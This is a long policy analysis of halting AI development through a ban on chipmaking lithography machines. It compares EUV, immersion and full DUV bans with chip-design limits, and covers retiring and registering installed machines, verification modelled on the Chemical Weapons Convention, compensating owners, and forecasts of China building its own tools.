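Consumers would lose little. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, the best phone chip made in China when it launched in late 2025, performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to a SemiAnalysis assessment that Lee reports. Laptops would probably fall back by a similar amount. Flash memory does not need EUV, and Micron was still making high-bandwidth memory without it in 2024. Most chips in cars, medical devices and weapons come from older processes, although the computers in driver-assistance systems would perform worse.

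Prices would rise, however. Without EUV, designers also have to make dies bigger, as Stokel-Walker notes, so each wafer yields fewer. *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss doubts low-yield multiple patterning can work commercially in the long run. Zeiss supplies the EUV mirrors, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the doubt applies only to fabs that have to make a profit.

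### Banning immersion machines as well

Banning immersion machines would do much more damage to AI. In the late 1990s nobody knew an affordable way to print details below 100 nm, according to *Decades of innovation*, a history from Sandia, one of the American laboratories that developed EUV. Dry machines using 193 nm light later printed details smaller than that. Intel used them for its "45 nm" chips in 2007, exposing the most demanding layers twice, and the industry then moved to immersion.

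Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, a "90 nm" graphics card from 2006, is an example of what dry machines could make at the time. About 2,900 of them would match the peak speed of one H100. That comparison overstates the effect of the ban, because the card's engineers were designing for games and knew nothing of today's AI chips, and a chip designed now for the same process would do far better. Even at the largest possible die size, it would hold only about a seventieth as many transistors as an H100. Matching 100,000 H100s would take at least seven million such chips. Each would use much more energy per calculation, so a secret project of that size would be very hard to power and even harder to hide.

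The losses outside AI would be just as large. The first iPhone, from 2007, had a "90 nm" processor and 128 megabytes of working memory, about a hundredth of what an expensive phone had in 2025. A standard memory chip of that period held one gigabit, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory would need 128 of them instead of the eight 16-gigabit chips it can use today. Makers of flash memory might lose less, since they now add capacity mainly by stacking layers. People could still buy new phones and laptops, but they would be slow and hot by current standards, and much modern software would not run on them.

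Banning immersion machines would also affect cars, because these machines make "28 nm" chips, which Ball counts among the "legacy" chips that ordinary goods depend on. He attributes the shortages of cars and appliances during the Covid pandemic largely to a lack of these older chips. Carmakers lost production of several million vehicles in 2021 alone, even though the fabs were still running. An immersion ban would permanently stop part of the supply of such goods unless engineers redesigned them around coarser chips, which can take years for a safety-critical part. Much medical and military equipment uses chips coarse enough for dry machines to make, but imaging, radar and communications systems increasingly rely on newer chips.

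The limit on dry machines is softer than the dates suggest. The best dry lenses have a numerical aperture of about 0.93. To make the 64 nm metal pitch of TSMC's "16 nm" and "12 nm" nodes by halving the pitch once, a dry machine has to print lines with a half-pitch of 64 nm. The resolution formula then gives:

k1 = 64 × 0.93 / 193 ≈ 0.31

This k1 is difficult to achieve but above the physical limit of 0.25. Halving the pitch twice would in principle reach the 40 nm pitch of the "7 nm" node, with a k1 of about 0.39. The cuts and connections would again take extra exposures. No fab has had a reason to try this on a commercial scale, because immersion machines were available, but SMIC's progress with immersion suggests that someone might. If the V100 were made this way, about eight of them would match one H100.

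### Banning all DUV machines

The online commenter who proposed the lithography ban wanted to retire all DUV and EUV machines and return chips to roughly the level of 2005. These aims conflict, because the best chips of 2005 were made with dry DUV machines. Without DUV or EUV, the best option would be 365 nm light. Chipmakers had adopted it by the mid-1980s, according to Glitchwire's *The Light That Makes Everything Work*, and moved to 248 nm light when they reached "250 nm" chips in the late 1990s. Intel's first Pentium II, a "350 nm" processor from 1997, had 7.5 million transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

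A full DUV ban would end AI chip production more thoroughly than any other option, but it would also affect nearly every digital product. According to Glitchwire, Zeiss says that light of 193, 248 or 365 nm prints more than 95% of all chip structures. The ban would affect somewhat less than that, because 365 nm machines would remain legal. Even the RAD750, a radiation-hardened processor from 2001 that runs NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance Mars rovers, uses a "250 nm" or finer process. So do many of the low-power chips in pacemakers and hearing aids. Simple power and sensor chips could still be made.

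A broader ban would probably not add enough protection over an immersion ban to justify what would be lost. It would mostly prevent the use of dry machines with heavy multiple patterning, which governments could limit with less disruption by capping how accurately dry machines align their layers. If 2005 is the target, the immersion ban is the better match.

### Limiting designs instead of machines

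A design limit would let fabs keep every machine and forbid them to print powerful AI chips. It needs a definition of an AI chip. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, counts any chip that reaches two values:

- a total processing performance of at least 4,000
- a performance density of at least 4

Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its total processing performance is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the die in square millimetres, about 19.4 for the H100. The two thresholds lie just below the A100's scores.

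AI 2027 used this definition to count chips, but it would make a poor law. A designer could sell a chip that scored 3,900, and four of them would nearly match an H100. If governments lowered the threshold to prevent this, the law would cover ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers from 2022, already scores about 5,300. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, studied the same problem in export controls. Its paper *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* reports finding no technical definition that chip designers could not get around, and recommends continuing to treat data-centre chips and consumer chips differently for now. That may be good enough for a trade rule, but under a permanent ban every chip designer would have years to look for loopholes.

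Inspectors would at least have something physical to check, because a fab cannot print a chip without a set of masks made for that design. A set for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars. The inspectors would have to work out from the masks what the finished chip could do. Large blocks of identical arithmetic units are hard to hide, but a phone processor also contains some for its camera and speech functions, so officials would have to decide how many to allow.

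Astral Codex Ten describes an even looser rule, under which fabs would keep making AI chips but sell them only to licensed customers. Under either rule, consumers would keep nearly everything they would lose under an immersion ban. But both rules would be easy to reverse, like all supervision of working fabs.

### Writing the definition

A legal definition of a banned machine could use its wavelength, its resolution, its overlay accuracy (how precisely it places one layer on top of another) or the number of wafers it prints per hour. Fedasiuk and Torres recommend similar criteria for export controls: wavelength, aperture, overlay and whether the machine uses immersion. They want regulators to judge a machine by what it can do, because the current rules rely too much on what buyers say they will do with it.

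Some of these measurements are harder to evade than others. An owner cannot change a machine's wavelength without replacing its light source and optics. Numerical aperture is nearly as hard to change, and it separates dry machines from immersion machines because no dry machine can exceed 1. An immersion ban could cover every machine with a wavelength below 193 nm and every 193 nm machine with a numerical aperture above 1. An inspector could confirm both from the hardware. The rule should apply regardless of who built the machine. @lithos_graphein considers Nikon's immersion machines as good as ASML's, although advanced fabs do not use them, and Chinese firms make about five DUV machines a year, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

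Overlay and speed are much weaker criteria because they depend partly on software, sensors and calibration. The Dutch export rules of 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less on a single machine. The best-known case is ASML's NXT:1980i, which was not covered because ASML rated its overlay error at about 1.6 nm, even though it can help make "7 nm" chips by multiple patterning. The Netherlands tightened its controls in September 2024. A year later, Ball told Congress that certain Chinese firms could still buy the NXT:1980i to make older kinds of chips, and that buyers stockpiled the machines or moved them to advanced production lines.

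Owners can also improve a machine after delivery. In December 2024 the United States restricted software that could "jailbreak" DUV machines into settings suited to multiple patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese engineers kept building their own tools for this. They expect some buyers to import restricted components separately and assemble the machine domestically. They think this would be much slower than buying a complete machine, but they want controls on vital parts to follow. Ball adds that some components of EUV machines are still legal to sell to China.

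Most of these problems come from trying to allow some immersion machines while forbidding others. Export controls have to do that because they are meant to keep ordinary trade going. A worldwide immersion ban would cover a machine whether its overlay error was 1.5 or 1.6 nm. It would need an overlay limit only for dry machines, to discourage multiple patterning, and upgrades would cause the same trouble for that limit. A limit on wafers per hour could exempt slow research equipment, but it would have to apply to the combined output of an owner's machines, since fifty slow machines can do the work of one fast one.

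### Methods the definition might miss

Several ways of patterning chips use no DUV or EUV light. A nanoimprint machine presses a patterned stamp into a soft film on the wafer. Canon put one on sale in October 2023 that makes lines 14 nm wide, which it considers fine enough for a "5 nm" chip, and shipped one to a research consortium in Texas the following year. Chipmakers have tested the method mainly for memory, because a memory chip has spare cells to replace faulty ones. Processors tolerate fewer defects, and a stamp that touches the wafer can spread a defect to every chip it prints. A ban needs to name nanoimprint more than any other alternative, because a working machine is already on the market and a rule based on wavelength would not apply to it.

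Electron-beam lithography draws the pattern directly with a beam of electrons. Researchers first did this in 1960, and IBM had about 30 such machines by the 1980s. Chipmakers now use electron beams mostly to make masks, because drawing a whole wafer takes so long. As a rough calculation, take a resist that needs 100 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre, a pattern that covers half the wafer (about 350 square centimetres), and a strong beam of 100 nanoamperes:

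time = 0.0001 × 350 / 0.0000001 = 350,000 seconds, or about four days

An immersion machine exposes a wafer in 11 to 13 seconds. An electron-beam machine with a single beam would finish about seven wafers a year if each had a dozen fine layers, and fewer in practice because the finest patterns need weaker beams. Machines with many parallel beams would be faster. The Dutch company Mapper spent years developing one before it went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML then bought its patents. A ban could probably exempt single-beam machines used by laboratories and mask makers, but it should cover multi-beam machines that pattern wafers.

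X-rays have even shorter wavelengths than EUV light. IBM worked on X-ray lithography for years and gave it up in the 1990s. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, revived the idea in October 2025 with a machine that gets its X-rays from a particle accelerator. It announced that it had printed 12 nm features and planned to produce chips from 2028. Another American company, xLight, wants to use an accelerator to make ordinary EUV light. NIST, the US standards institute, announced a non-binding letter of intent to give xLight up to $150 million. A ban on all wavelengths below 193 nm would cover both companies' machines, whereas one that named only 13.5 nm light would miss Substrate's. Accelerators themselves have many scientific and medical uses, so governments could not simply ban them.

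New materials might also help fabs make better chips with permitted machines. CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026) reports that a Chinese start-up plans to make "5 nm" chips without EUV by 2029, using materials only a few atoms thick. But many promising transistor materials have never left the laboratory.

Chipmakers already make up for slower chips by mounting several older dies in one package or linking many packages in a data centre, and a ban on lithography machines would not cover this however it defined them. Zeiss says that such packaging improves performance but cannot fully replace EUV, according to *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check* (Kuo, 2026). AI developers may not need a full replacement, since a developer who can get three times as many chips and twice as much electricity can do without the latest process. Packaging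 therefore weakens an EUV-only ban considerably. It weakens an immersion ban less, because the developer would need dozens of times as many chips and would lose much of the gain to moving data between them.

### Whether consumers would lose only AI

Some supporters of dismantling the AI chip industry say that consumers would lose little except AI if a decade of progress in hardware were undone. The evidence from China mostly supports the claim about consumers. A three-year lag in phone performance is a small loss, and many people keep a phone that long anyway. Even a phone from 2016 could handle maps, video and banking. People would notice shorter battery life and weaker cameras more than any missing function.

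The part about AI is much weaker. The leading chips of 2016 were "16 nm" and "14 nm" chips, and the V100 came out a year later on a slightly improved version of TSMC's "16 nm" process. If the world lost ten years of manufacturing progress but kept what it has learned about chip design, it could still make a chip at least as good as the V100. Training would cost several times more, but a rich company or government could pay for it. To prevent powerful AI by restricting machines alone, governments would have to set manufacturing back nearly twenty years, and consumers would lose a great deal.

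A reader of one such proposal asked whether it meant closing TSMC. The reader assumed it didn't, since people were supposed to keep buying phones and laptops, but the proposal also mentioned closing mines, which suggested an end to everything made from high-quality silicon. Whether TSMC would close depends on what is banned. Under an EUV-only ban, TSMC would close or convert its newest fabs, which brought in about 60% of its wafer revenue in late 2025, and keep the rest. Under an immersion ban, it would survive but make only simple chips. Under a limit on chip designs, it would keep all its fabs and lose only its AI customers. Of the three, only the design limit would stop AI chips while letting people keep buying today's phones, but it is also the easiest to reverse.

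### Training AI on phones and laptops

Another worry is that if a ban spared consumer chips, someone could link enough of them to replace a data centre. Plan A estimates that one frontier model would require 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Several billion are in use, so that would be hundreds of millions of devices. Astral Codex Ten says the Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many, but not in secret.

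The estimate is so high because small chips work badly together. Training requires them to exchange results constantly, but home internet connections are slow, and a large model does not fit in a phone's memory. The largest successful training run spread over distant sites has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, even though it used proper AI chips.

That protection depends on the research halt. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the share of the world's devices needed to train a model as capable as today's best would drop a hundredfold in a little over four years, to 0.05–0.1%. That is a few million devices, and criminals have secretly taken control of that many computers before. Slow connections between the devices would still hinder training, but researchers without data centres would look for better ways to train over them.

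Growth in the number of devices matters less. At current rates, the computing power of the world's consumer devices would double by the mid-2030s. If a doubling seemed likely, Plan A would have governments cap production through tradable permits, or have chipmakers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, which would take at least two years. An EUV-only ban would not solve the problem, because "7 nm" phones and laptops are powerful enough to contribute to it. After an immersion ban, the problem would slowly disappear as people replaced their current devices with weaker ones.

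## Stopping production and retiring the machines already installed

Whichever machines a ban covered, governments would have to stop ASML and its few competitors from making more and then retire those already in fabs. The second task is much larger, because chipmakers keep lithography machines for decades.

### The machines in use

All About Industries' *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China* cites ASML documents listing 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired. None of them is in China. The split among other countries has to be inferred from who owns the machines. TSMC said in 2024 that it had 56% of all installed EUV machines. If it has kept that share, it has about 175, nearly all in Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea own most of the others. Intel has some in the United States and Ireland, and Micron has some in Taiwan and Japan.

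Immersion machines are more numerous and harder to count. ASML sold about 1,070 from 2014 to 2025. Older machines and Nikon's probably bring the world total to at least 1,500, though this is a rough estimate. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) reports that Chinese fabs had imported about 343 ASML immersion machines by early 2026, some of which may no longer run. About 270 are a single model, the NXT:1980i. China therefore has perhaps a fifth of the world's immersion machines. Most of the others are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan.

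ASML's *Financial performance*, another part of its 2025 annual report, gives total DUV sales. Subtracting the immersion machines leaves the older kinds:

| Machines ASML sold | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | 44 | 48 |
| Immersion DUV | 129 | 131 |
| Dry DUV and 365 nm | 245 | 148 |

ASML sold 153 new machines of all kinds in the first half of 2026 (ASML, 2026). *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the company had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Both increases together would raise capacity by 69%.

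A ban on production would end this growth but leave the installed machines running. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Nearly all the machines in its PAS 5500 series, which dates from the early 1990s, are still working, and the company intends to support them until at least 2035.

A rough calculation shows how much the EUV machines alone could produce. Suppose each prints 70 wafer layers an hour on average, far below the 220 that ASML's newest standard model can manage, and each wafer needs 25 EUV layers:

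314 machines × 70 layers × 8,760 hours ≈ 193 million layers a year

193 million / 25 ≈ 7.7 million wafers a year

If each wafer holds 60 large dies and half of them work, this capacity would yield about 230 million dies the size of an H100, many times what the AI industry buys. Fabs now use most of the capacity for phones, laptops and memory, and the makers of high-bandwidth memory could not supply so many AI processors. But if governments banned only new machines, fabs could keep increasing AI chip output for years by making fewer phone chips. The stronger form of the proposal therefore also bans owning the machines.

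### Stopping deliveries

The Dutch government already decides where ASML may export its advanced machines. To ban production, it would also need a law against building them and selling them within Europe. Germany could separately stop production by stopping Zeiss, which supplies the optics. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates China for the US Congress, quotes ASML as admitting that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Japan would have to stop Nikon and Canon, and China its own small producers.

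The ban would have to cover used machines and upgrades as well as new machines. ASML sold 17 used machines in the first half of 2026, and it refurbishes and upgrades others. In 2025 it brought EUV machines already in customers' fabs up to their full speed of 220 wafers an hour, which increased output without new machines. Governments would also have to decide what to do with half-built machines and with ASML's order backlog, which was worth €38.8 billion at the end of 2025. Stores of spare parts matter too, because a large enough store contains most of the parts needed to build a machine.

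### Cutting off parts and servicing

If an owner refused to give up a machine, ASML could stop servicing it. EUV machines would deteriorate quickly. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) explains that they need continuous adjustment and a steady supply of parts and software. About 10,000 ASML support engineers work twelve-hour shifts in customers' fabs. Each trains for close to a year before working unsupervised, and much of the skill is hard to write down. For example, one engineer felt a barely noticeable warp in a cooling hose, which would have stopped the whole machine if it had burst.

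Immersion machines are more robust, and people who know the industry disagree about how long they would last without ASML's maintenance. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), by the American security think tank CNAS, predicts that China's immersion machines would degrade significantly in just a year. The evidence is one unnamed expert's statement that ASML has to maintain the machines about every six months, which does not show how fast they would decline if maintenance stopped. CNAS was also arguing for a cut-off of maintenance, which the Senate version of the MATCH Act would impose on China.

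Writing in *Lithography* in 2024, Lithos Graphien expected a slower decline. The pen name suggests this is the same engineer as @lithos_graphein, so the two articles are probably not independent evidence. Graphien wrote that immersion machines often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a spare part. At the time, the Netherlands was reportedly about to let ASML's licences for sending parts to some Chinese customers lapse at the end of the year. Graphien thought the affected machines would keep running well into 2025 and perhaps beyond, and that their owners might stockpile parts, but that each machine would eventually end up idle.

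ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that the machines would keep running because other technicians would soon take over the repairs, according to Huxiu. He has a commercial reason to oppose a cut-off. Servicing and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, and JPMorgan analysts think the MATCH Act could at worst halve what it earns from servicing immersion machines, according to Pascoe (2026), in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*. But some evidence supports him. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese fabs were already improving older immersion machines with grey-market parts and reverse engineering. A reader of Graphien's article pointed to a news report that Russia still gets parts for its old ASML machines, mostly through China.

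However, according to an unconfirmed story reported by TechSpot, Chinese engineers took a DUV machine apart, could not get it working again and had to call ASML. Even if the story is true, it shows only that one team failed to reassemble a machine, which is harder than maintaining one.

Owners could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running. Since about 270 of China's immersion machines are the same model, their parts should be largely interchangeable. If the owners stripped one in four, about 200 would remain. This would work less well for parts that wear out at the same age in every machine.

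The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because CNAS writes about machines degrading and Graphien about machines stopping. A machine that has drifted slightly out of alignment can still print "28 nm" chips in one exposure, but it may spoil most "7 nm" chips, which need several exposures. Huxiu reports that Chinese fabs can do some daily maintenance themselves but rely heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules and trace difficult faults. A cut-off would therefore probably reduce AI chip output within a year or two, while many of the machines kept making simpler chips for much longer.

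Another objection, from @lithos_graphein, is that a cut-off would help China build its own machines. A Shanghai toolmaker would be able to service and take apart roughly 350 immersion machines, worth over $25 billion. It could also collect the data they generate, which even the fabs cannot see and which ASML uses to develop new models. The author bases this on 30 years in lithography, and assumes that access to the machines and their data would be enough to build new ones. Gilli and colleagues doubt this for EUV, since much of the knowledge needed to make the parts work together is unwritten and spread over many companies.

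Both arguments are about a country that keeps its machines. If every country joined a lithography ban, owners would surrender their machines, and ending servicing would be a precaution against cheating. If China stayed out, cutting off servicing would be one of the few ways left to limit its output, but would risk teaching it to do without ASML.

### Registering every machine

Governments should register the machines before they cut off servicing, because ASML's service records are the best guide to where the machines are. Graphien says ASML accounts for every one. ASML can also automatically detect interruptions and lost connections in EUV machines, according to All About Industries. Once ASML stopped servicing the machines, it would lose much of this information.

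A register of EUV machines would be short, with about 340 entries, all made by ASML. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department suspected that one of these machines had reached China. The department has published no evidence, and ASML denies it. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), ASML says the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, so moving one unnoticed would be close to impossible. Because one government doubted the manufacturer's count, even a register this short would need inspectors whom both sides trusted.

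Immersion machines would take more work. Inspectors would have to compare ASML's and Nikon's sales records with what owners declared, then visit the fabs and check serial numbers. Small gaps would matter, because one immersion machine could print the equivalent of about 125,000 H100s a year, by the estimate in the previous section. If the register missed 1% of 1,500 machines, those 15 could print the equivalent of almost 1.9 million H100s a year. However, they would need a complete fab around them, and a fab is much harder to hide than a machine.

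### Shutting the fabs and checking that they stay shut

Some wafers take six months to finish, so a fab that had to stop within three months would lose about half of those already in production. Governments could avoid most of this waste by forbidding fabs to start new wafers and letting them finish existing ones under inspection.

A closed fab is fairly easy to check from outside. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, assessed the tools for a halt for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of the plans they describe is a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They think rival countries could easily verify it without relying on each other. They also rate how ready each method is:

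| Method | Readiness | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a fab has shut, using satellite images and electricity monitoring | High | No technological hurdles |
| Watching for the construction of new fabs | High | No technological hurdles |
| Inspecting fabs that stay open | Medium | Significant effort needed |
| Restricting equipment and materials | Medium | Significant effort needed |
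| Tracking AI chips with built-in hardware | Low | No working prototype |

Barnett and colleagues call these ratings preliminary best estimates, and nobody has tested the methods on a closed fab. But the physical signs are clear enough. A working fab runs around the clock, so its cooling plant constantly gives off heat and its electricity use hardly varies. It also receives regular deliveries of chemicals and gases. After a full closure, most of this activity would stop, and satellites with heat sensors could detect the change.

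A fab whose owner hopes to reopen it would be harder to judge from outside. Its clean rooms need filtered air at a constant temperature and humidity even when no wafers are moving, and air handling, cooling and water treatment use roughly half of a fab's electricity. If the owner kept these systems running, power use might fall by only about half, which could also happen if the fab were still producing chips at a reduced rate. Inspectors would have to go inside, or at least meter the production equipment separately.

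The other is a fab that stays open legally. Under an immersion ban, many fabs would go on printing older chips with dry machines. Such a fab would look the same in satellite images whether or not it was hiding an immersion machine. The high rating for satellite checks applies to buildings that close completely, so an immersion ban would also depend on inspections, which Barnett and colleagues rate lower. But the inspectors would only have to look for a room-sized machine, not work out what each chip was for.

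### How countries closed their chemical weapons plants

Governments have closed a whole class of factories by treaty before. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and covered every plant that had made chemical weapons since 1946. A member had to stop production at once and close each plant within 90 days. It had to begin destroying its plants for the most dangerous agents within a year and finish within ten. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, checked the work.

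Closing a plant meant making it unusable before it was demolished. Workers disconnected equipment, fitted metal plates over pipe openings so that no chemicals could go in or out, and blocked the roads and railways used for heavy transport.

Fourteen countries declared 97 plants, destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful uses. The OPCW confirmed the last of Syria's plants as destroyed in 2018, 21 years after the treaty took effect, partly because Syria, Iraq and Libya had joined late. A member could convert a plant only if it showed a compelling need and the other members agreed. It had to destroy the specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguished the building from an ordinary chemical works. Inspectors could return for ten years afterwards. Libya converted its plant at Rabta into a medicines factory. The treaty's deadline for conversions had passed when Libya joined in 2004,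 so the members changed the rule to allow it.

A lithography ban could work in much the same way, with the lithography machine as the specialised equipment and the clean room as the building. A fab could give up its immersion machines and keep its etching equipment, staff and dry machines to make simpler chips. The high share of conversions, almost a quarter, suggests governments sign more readily when they can keep a useful factory.

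Governments can disable equipment quickly, as Syria's case shows. OPCW inspectors arrived at the start of October 2013, while the country was at war. By the end of the month, Syrian workers had used cutting torches and heavy vehicles to wreck the essential equipment at all the declared chemical weapons plants. Destroying the buildings and tunnels took almost five more years. But Syria had not declared its whole programme, and its forces used chemical weapons again. Inspectors can only confirm the destruction of equipment they know about, which is why the register matters so much.

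Chemical weapons plants were also easier to give up than fabs would be. Many had stood idle for years, most belonged to governments, and their products had no civilian buyers. Leading fabs are private, run at full capacity and earn very large profits. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors can oversee the closure of about a hundred factories across many countries, but it is weak evidence of whether governments would agree to close valuable ones.

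### Sealing or destroying the machines

Most supporters of a halt want it to last until researchers know how to build advanced AI safely. Barnett and colleagues list reversibility as a design goal for a halt. That favours sealing the machines over destroying them, since they took decades to develop and people might want them again.

The weakest way to seal a machine is with software. Lithos Graphien suggested that ASML could use a remote update to make restricted machines in China less accurate, and restore them later if the rules changed. A reader doubted that this would hold, because skilled engineers could undo the change. The reader is probably right in the case of a permanent ban, since the owner would control the machine for years.

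Removing a vital part would be safer. The optics are the obvious choice, because ASML can get replacements only from Zeiss. An international body could store them in another country while the rest of the machine stayed in the fab. The owner could not print anything without them, and inspectors could see at a glance that they were missing. Zeiss and ASML would have to remove them carefully, and reinstalling them would probably take months. This would work only if the country that held the optics did not want to restart production itself.

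Destroying the machines gives more protection than sealing them if a government leaves the agreement, because that government could break the seals and might be making AI chips again within a year.

This advantage would shrink over time, because sealed machines would not stay ready for use. To keep its PAS 5500 machines from the 1990s running, ASML has had to redesign obsolete electronics, recover lost documents and reverse-engineer its own parts. Suppliers had stopped making components, and experienced engineers were retiring. ASML faced these problems despite having a profitable business and thousands of engineers. After twenty years without production, sealed EUV machines might be almost as hard to restart as new ones would be to build.

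Destruction would therefore matter most in the first years, when governments would be least willing to agree to it. One compromise would be to follow the order used for chemical weapons plants. Owners would disable their machines within months and destroy them over the following decade, beginning with the EUV machines. Governments would then have several years to find out whether the agreement worked before most of the losses became permanent. But if the agreement collapsed early, most machines would still be intact.

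### Compensating the owners

Chipmakers bought their machines legally, and many would sue if governments took them without payment. The machines themselves are the smaller part of the bill. Gilli and colleagues put the price of a standard EUV machine at about $180 million, and @lithos_graphein's figures imply about $71 million for an immersion machine. Replacing the whole fleet would cost:

314 × $180 million + 1,500 × $71 million ≈ $163 billion

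Owners have already written off part of this, so the machines' book value is lower. But the owners would lose much more in future profits than in machines. TSMC alone had sales of about $120 billion in 2025, mostly from chips that need EUV or immersion machines. Compensating owners for lost profits could take trillions of dollars. ASML would also have a claim. Ten years of profit at its 2025 level of €9.6 billion would come to €96 billion, even without growth.

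Europe's power station closures suggest that governments can pay owners less compensation if they give them more notice. In 2019 the Netherlands banned coal-fired electricity but gave the newest plants until 2030. Two of their owners, RWE and Uniper, sued for compensation, and a court in The Hague rejected their claims in 2022, partly because the companies had years to adapt. The Dutch government paid €52.5 million to the owner of an older plant in Amsterdam that had to stop burning coal almost at once. Germany, which brought forward the closure of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident, paid their owners about €2.4 billion.

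Long notice would work badly for a lithography ban, because fabs would keep printing AI chips until the deadline and would have a strong incentive to print as many as they could. Governments that wanted a quick closure would have to pay for it. Waiting would raise the cost, because at 2025 sales and the prices above, each year of delay would add about $18 billion worth of EUV and immersion machines to the fleet.

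Payment rules could help with enforcement. If governments announced that they would buy machines at full price, chipmakers would order more, so only machines delivered to chipmakers before a fixed date should qualify. The payment could fall each year to reward owners who gave up their machines early. Governments could also pay per serial number, and only for machines handed over with their optics. Owners would then lose money on any machine they failed to declare, and inspectors could concentrate on the unclaimed serial numbers.

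## Preventing the machines from being rebuilt

Once the machines were gone, a government that wanted new AI chips would have to build its own machines, either openly after leaving the agreement or secretly while pretending to keep it. Nobody has tried this under a worldwide ban. The closest case is China, where a state-backed company began working on lithography machines in 2002 and fabs have had no legal access to EUV machines since 2019.

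### A forecast based on ASML's history

In their June 2026 forecast for the AI Futures Project and the website The Substrate, Low and colleagues estimate when China will be able to do without ASML. Their two milestones are large-scale commercial production of "7 nm" chips on Chinese immersion machines and of "5 nm" or better chips on Chinese EUV machines. They give little weight to prototypes, because a machine can print a few good chips in a laboratory long before a fab can depend on it. ASML shipped its first EUV test machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV commercially until 2019.

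ASML dominates both markets, so the forecast uses the company's history as the baseline. One calculation starts from the year China began and adds the time the whole industry needed to reach a milestone. The other matches China's best current machine to the most similar old ASML machine and adds the time ASML needed to get from that machine to the milestone.

| Milestone | Baseline | Earliest date | Latest date |
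|---|---|---|---|
| "7 nm" chips on Chinese immersion machines | Whole industry | 2002 + 30 years = 2032 | 2011 + 27 years = 2038 |
| "7 nm" chips on Chinese immersion machines | Most similar ASML machine | 2025 + 8 years = 2033 | 2025 + 11 years = 2036 |
| "5 nm" chips on Chinese EUV machines | Whole industry | 2015 + 23 years = 2038 | 2021 + 23 years = 2044 |
| "5 nm" chips on Chinese EUV machines | Most similar ASML machine | 2025 + 12 years = 2037 | 2025 + 14 years = 2039 |

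The 30 years in the top row run from 1988, when Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research, to 2018, when TSMC began making "7 nm" chips. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's leading lithography firm, started in 2002. The second row is based on Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked company founded in 2022. Low and colleagues judge that its 2025 prototype is about as good as ASML's 2007 machines. ASML had a machine capable of making "7 nm" chips eight years later, in 2015, and TSMC was mass-producing them three years after that, in 2018.

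They conclude that any forecast should start from the mid-2030s for immersion and the late 2030s for EUV. The two calculations agree fairly well, but both assume that China will move at ASML's pace, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The industry-wide calculation also counts years in which SMEE achieved little as progress. SMEE has sold hardly any of the "90 nm" machines it first built in 2011.

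China could move faster than ASML did. ASML tried xenon in its EUV light source before it settled on tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that experiment. They can also hire ASML's people, steal its files and take its machines apart, and the state's main chip fund has about $48 billion for its current phase. But ASML could rely on Zeiss and TRUMPF, which already led their fields, whereas many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects. Chinese fabs have also preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them, so domestic toolmakers have had few real wafers to learn from. Low and colleagues do not say how many years these factors add or remove, but they think anyone who expects either milestone before 2030 needs a strong argument.

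### What Chinese engineers have built so far

Less than six weeks after the forecast came out, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion machines. Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ChinaTechNews.com's *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026) presented this as undermining the forecast.

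The news fits the forecast better than that. According to James, the first machines will go to three Chinese chipmakers for testing, and many critical parts come from Japan. The machines reportedly print "28 nm" chips in one exposure and can reach "7 nm" by multiple patterning, but nobody has published their speed or overlay accuracy. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's design with ASML's NXT:1950i, which Low and colleagues date to 2009. From there, ASML took six years to build a machine capable of "7 nm" chips, and TSMC took nine to mass-produce them. Starting the same count from 2026 gives:

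2026 + 6 = 2032

2026 + 9 = 2035

That is one year earlier than the original range of 2033 to 2036. Even a one-year shift may be too large, because the NXT:1950i was a finished product and Aishengna's machine still has to pass its tests.

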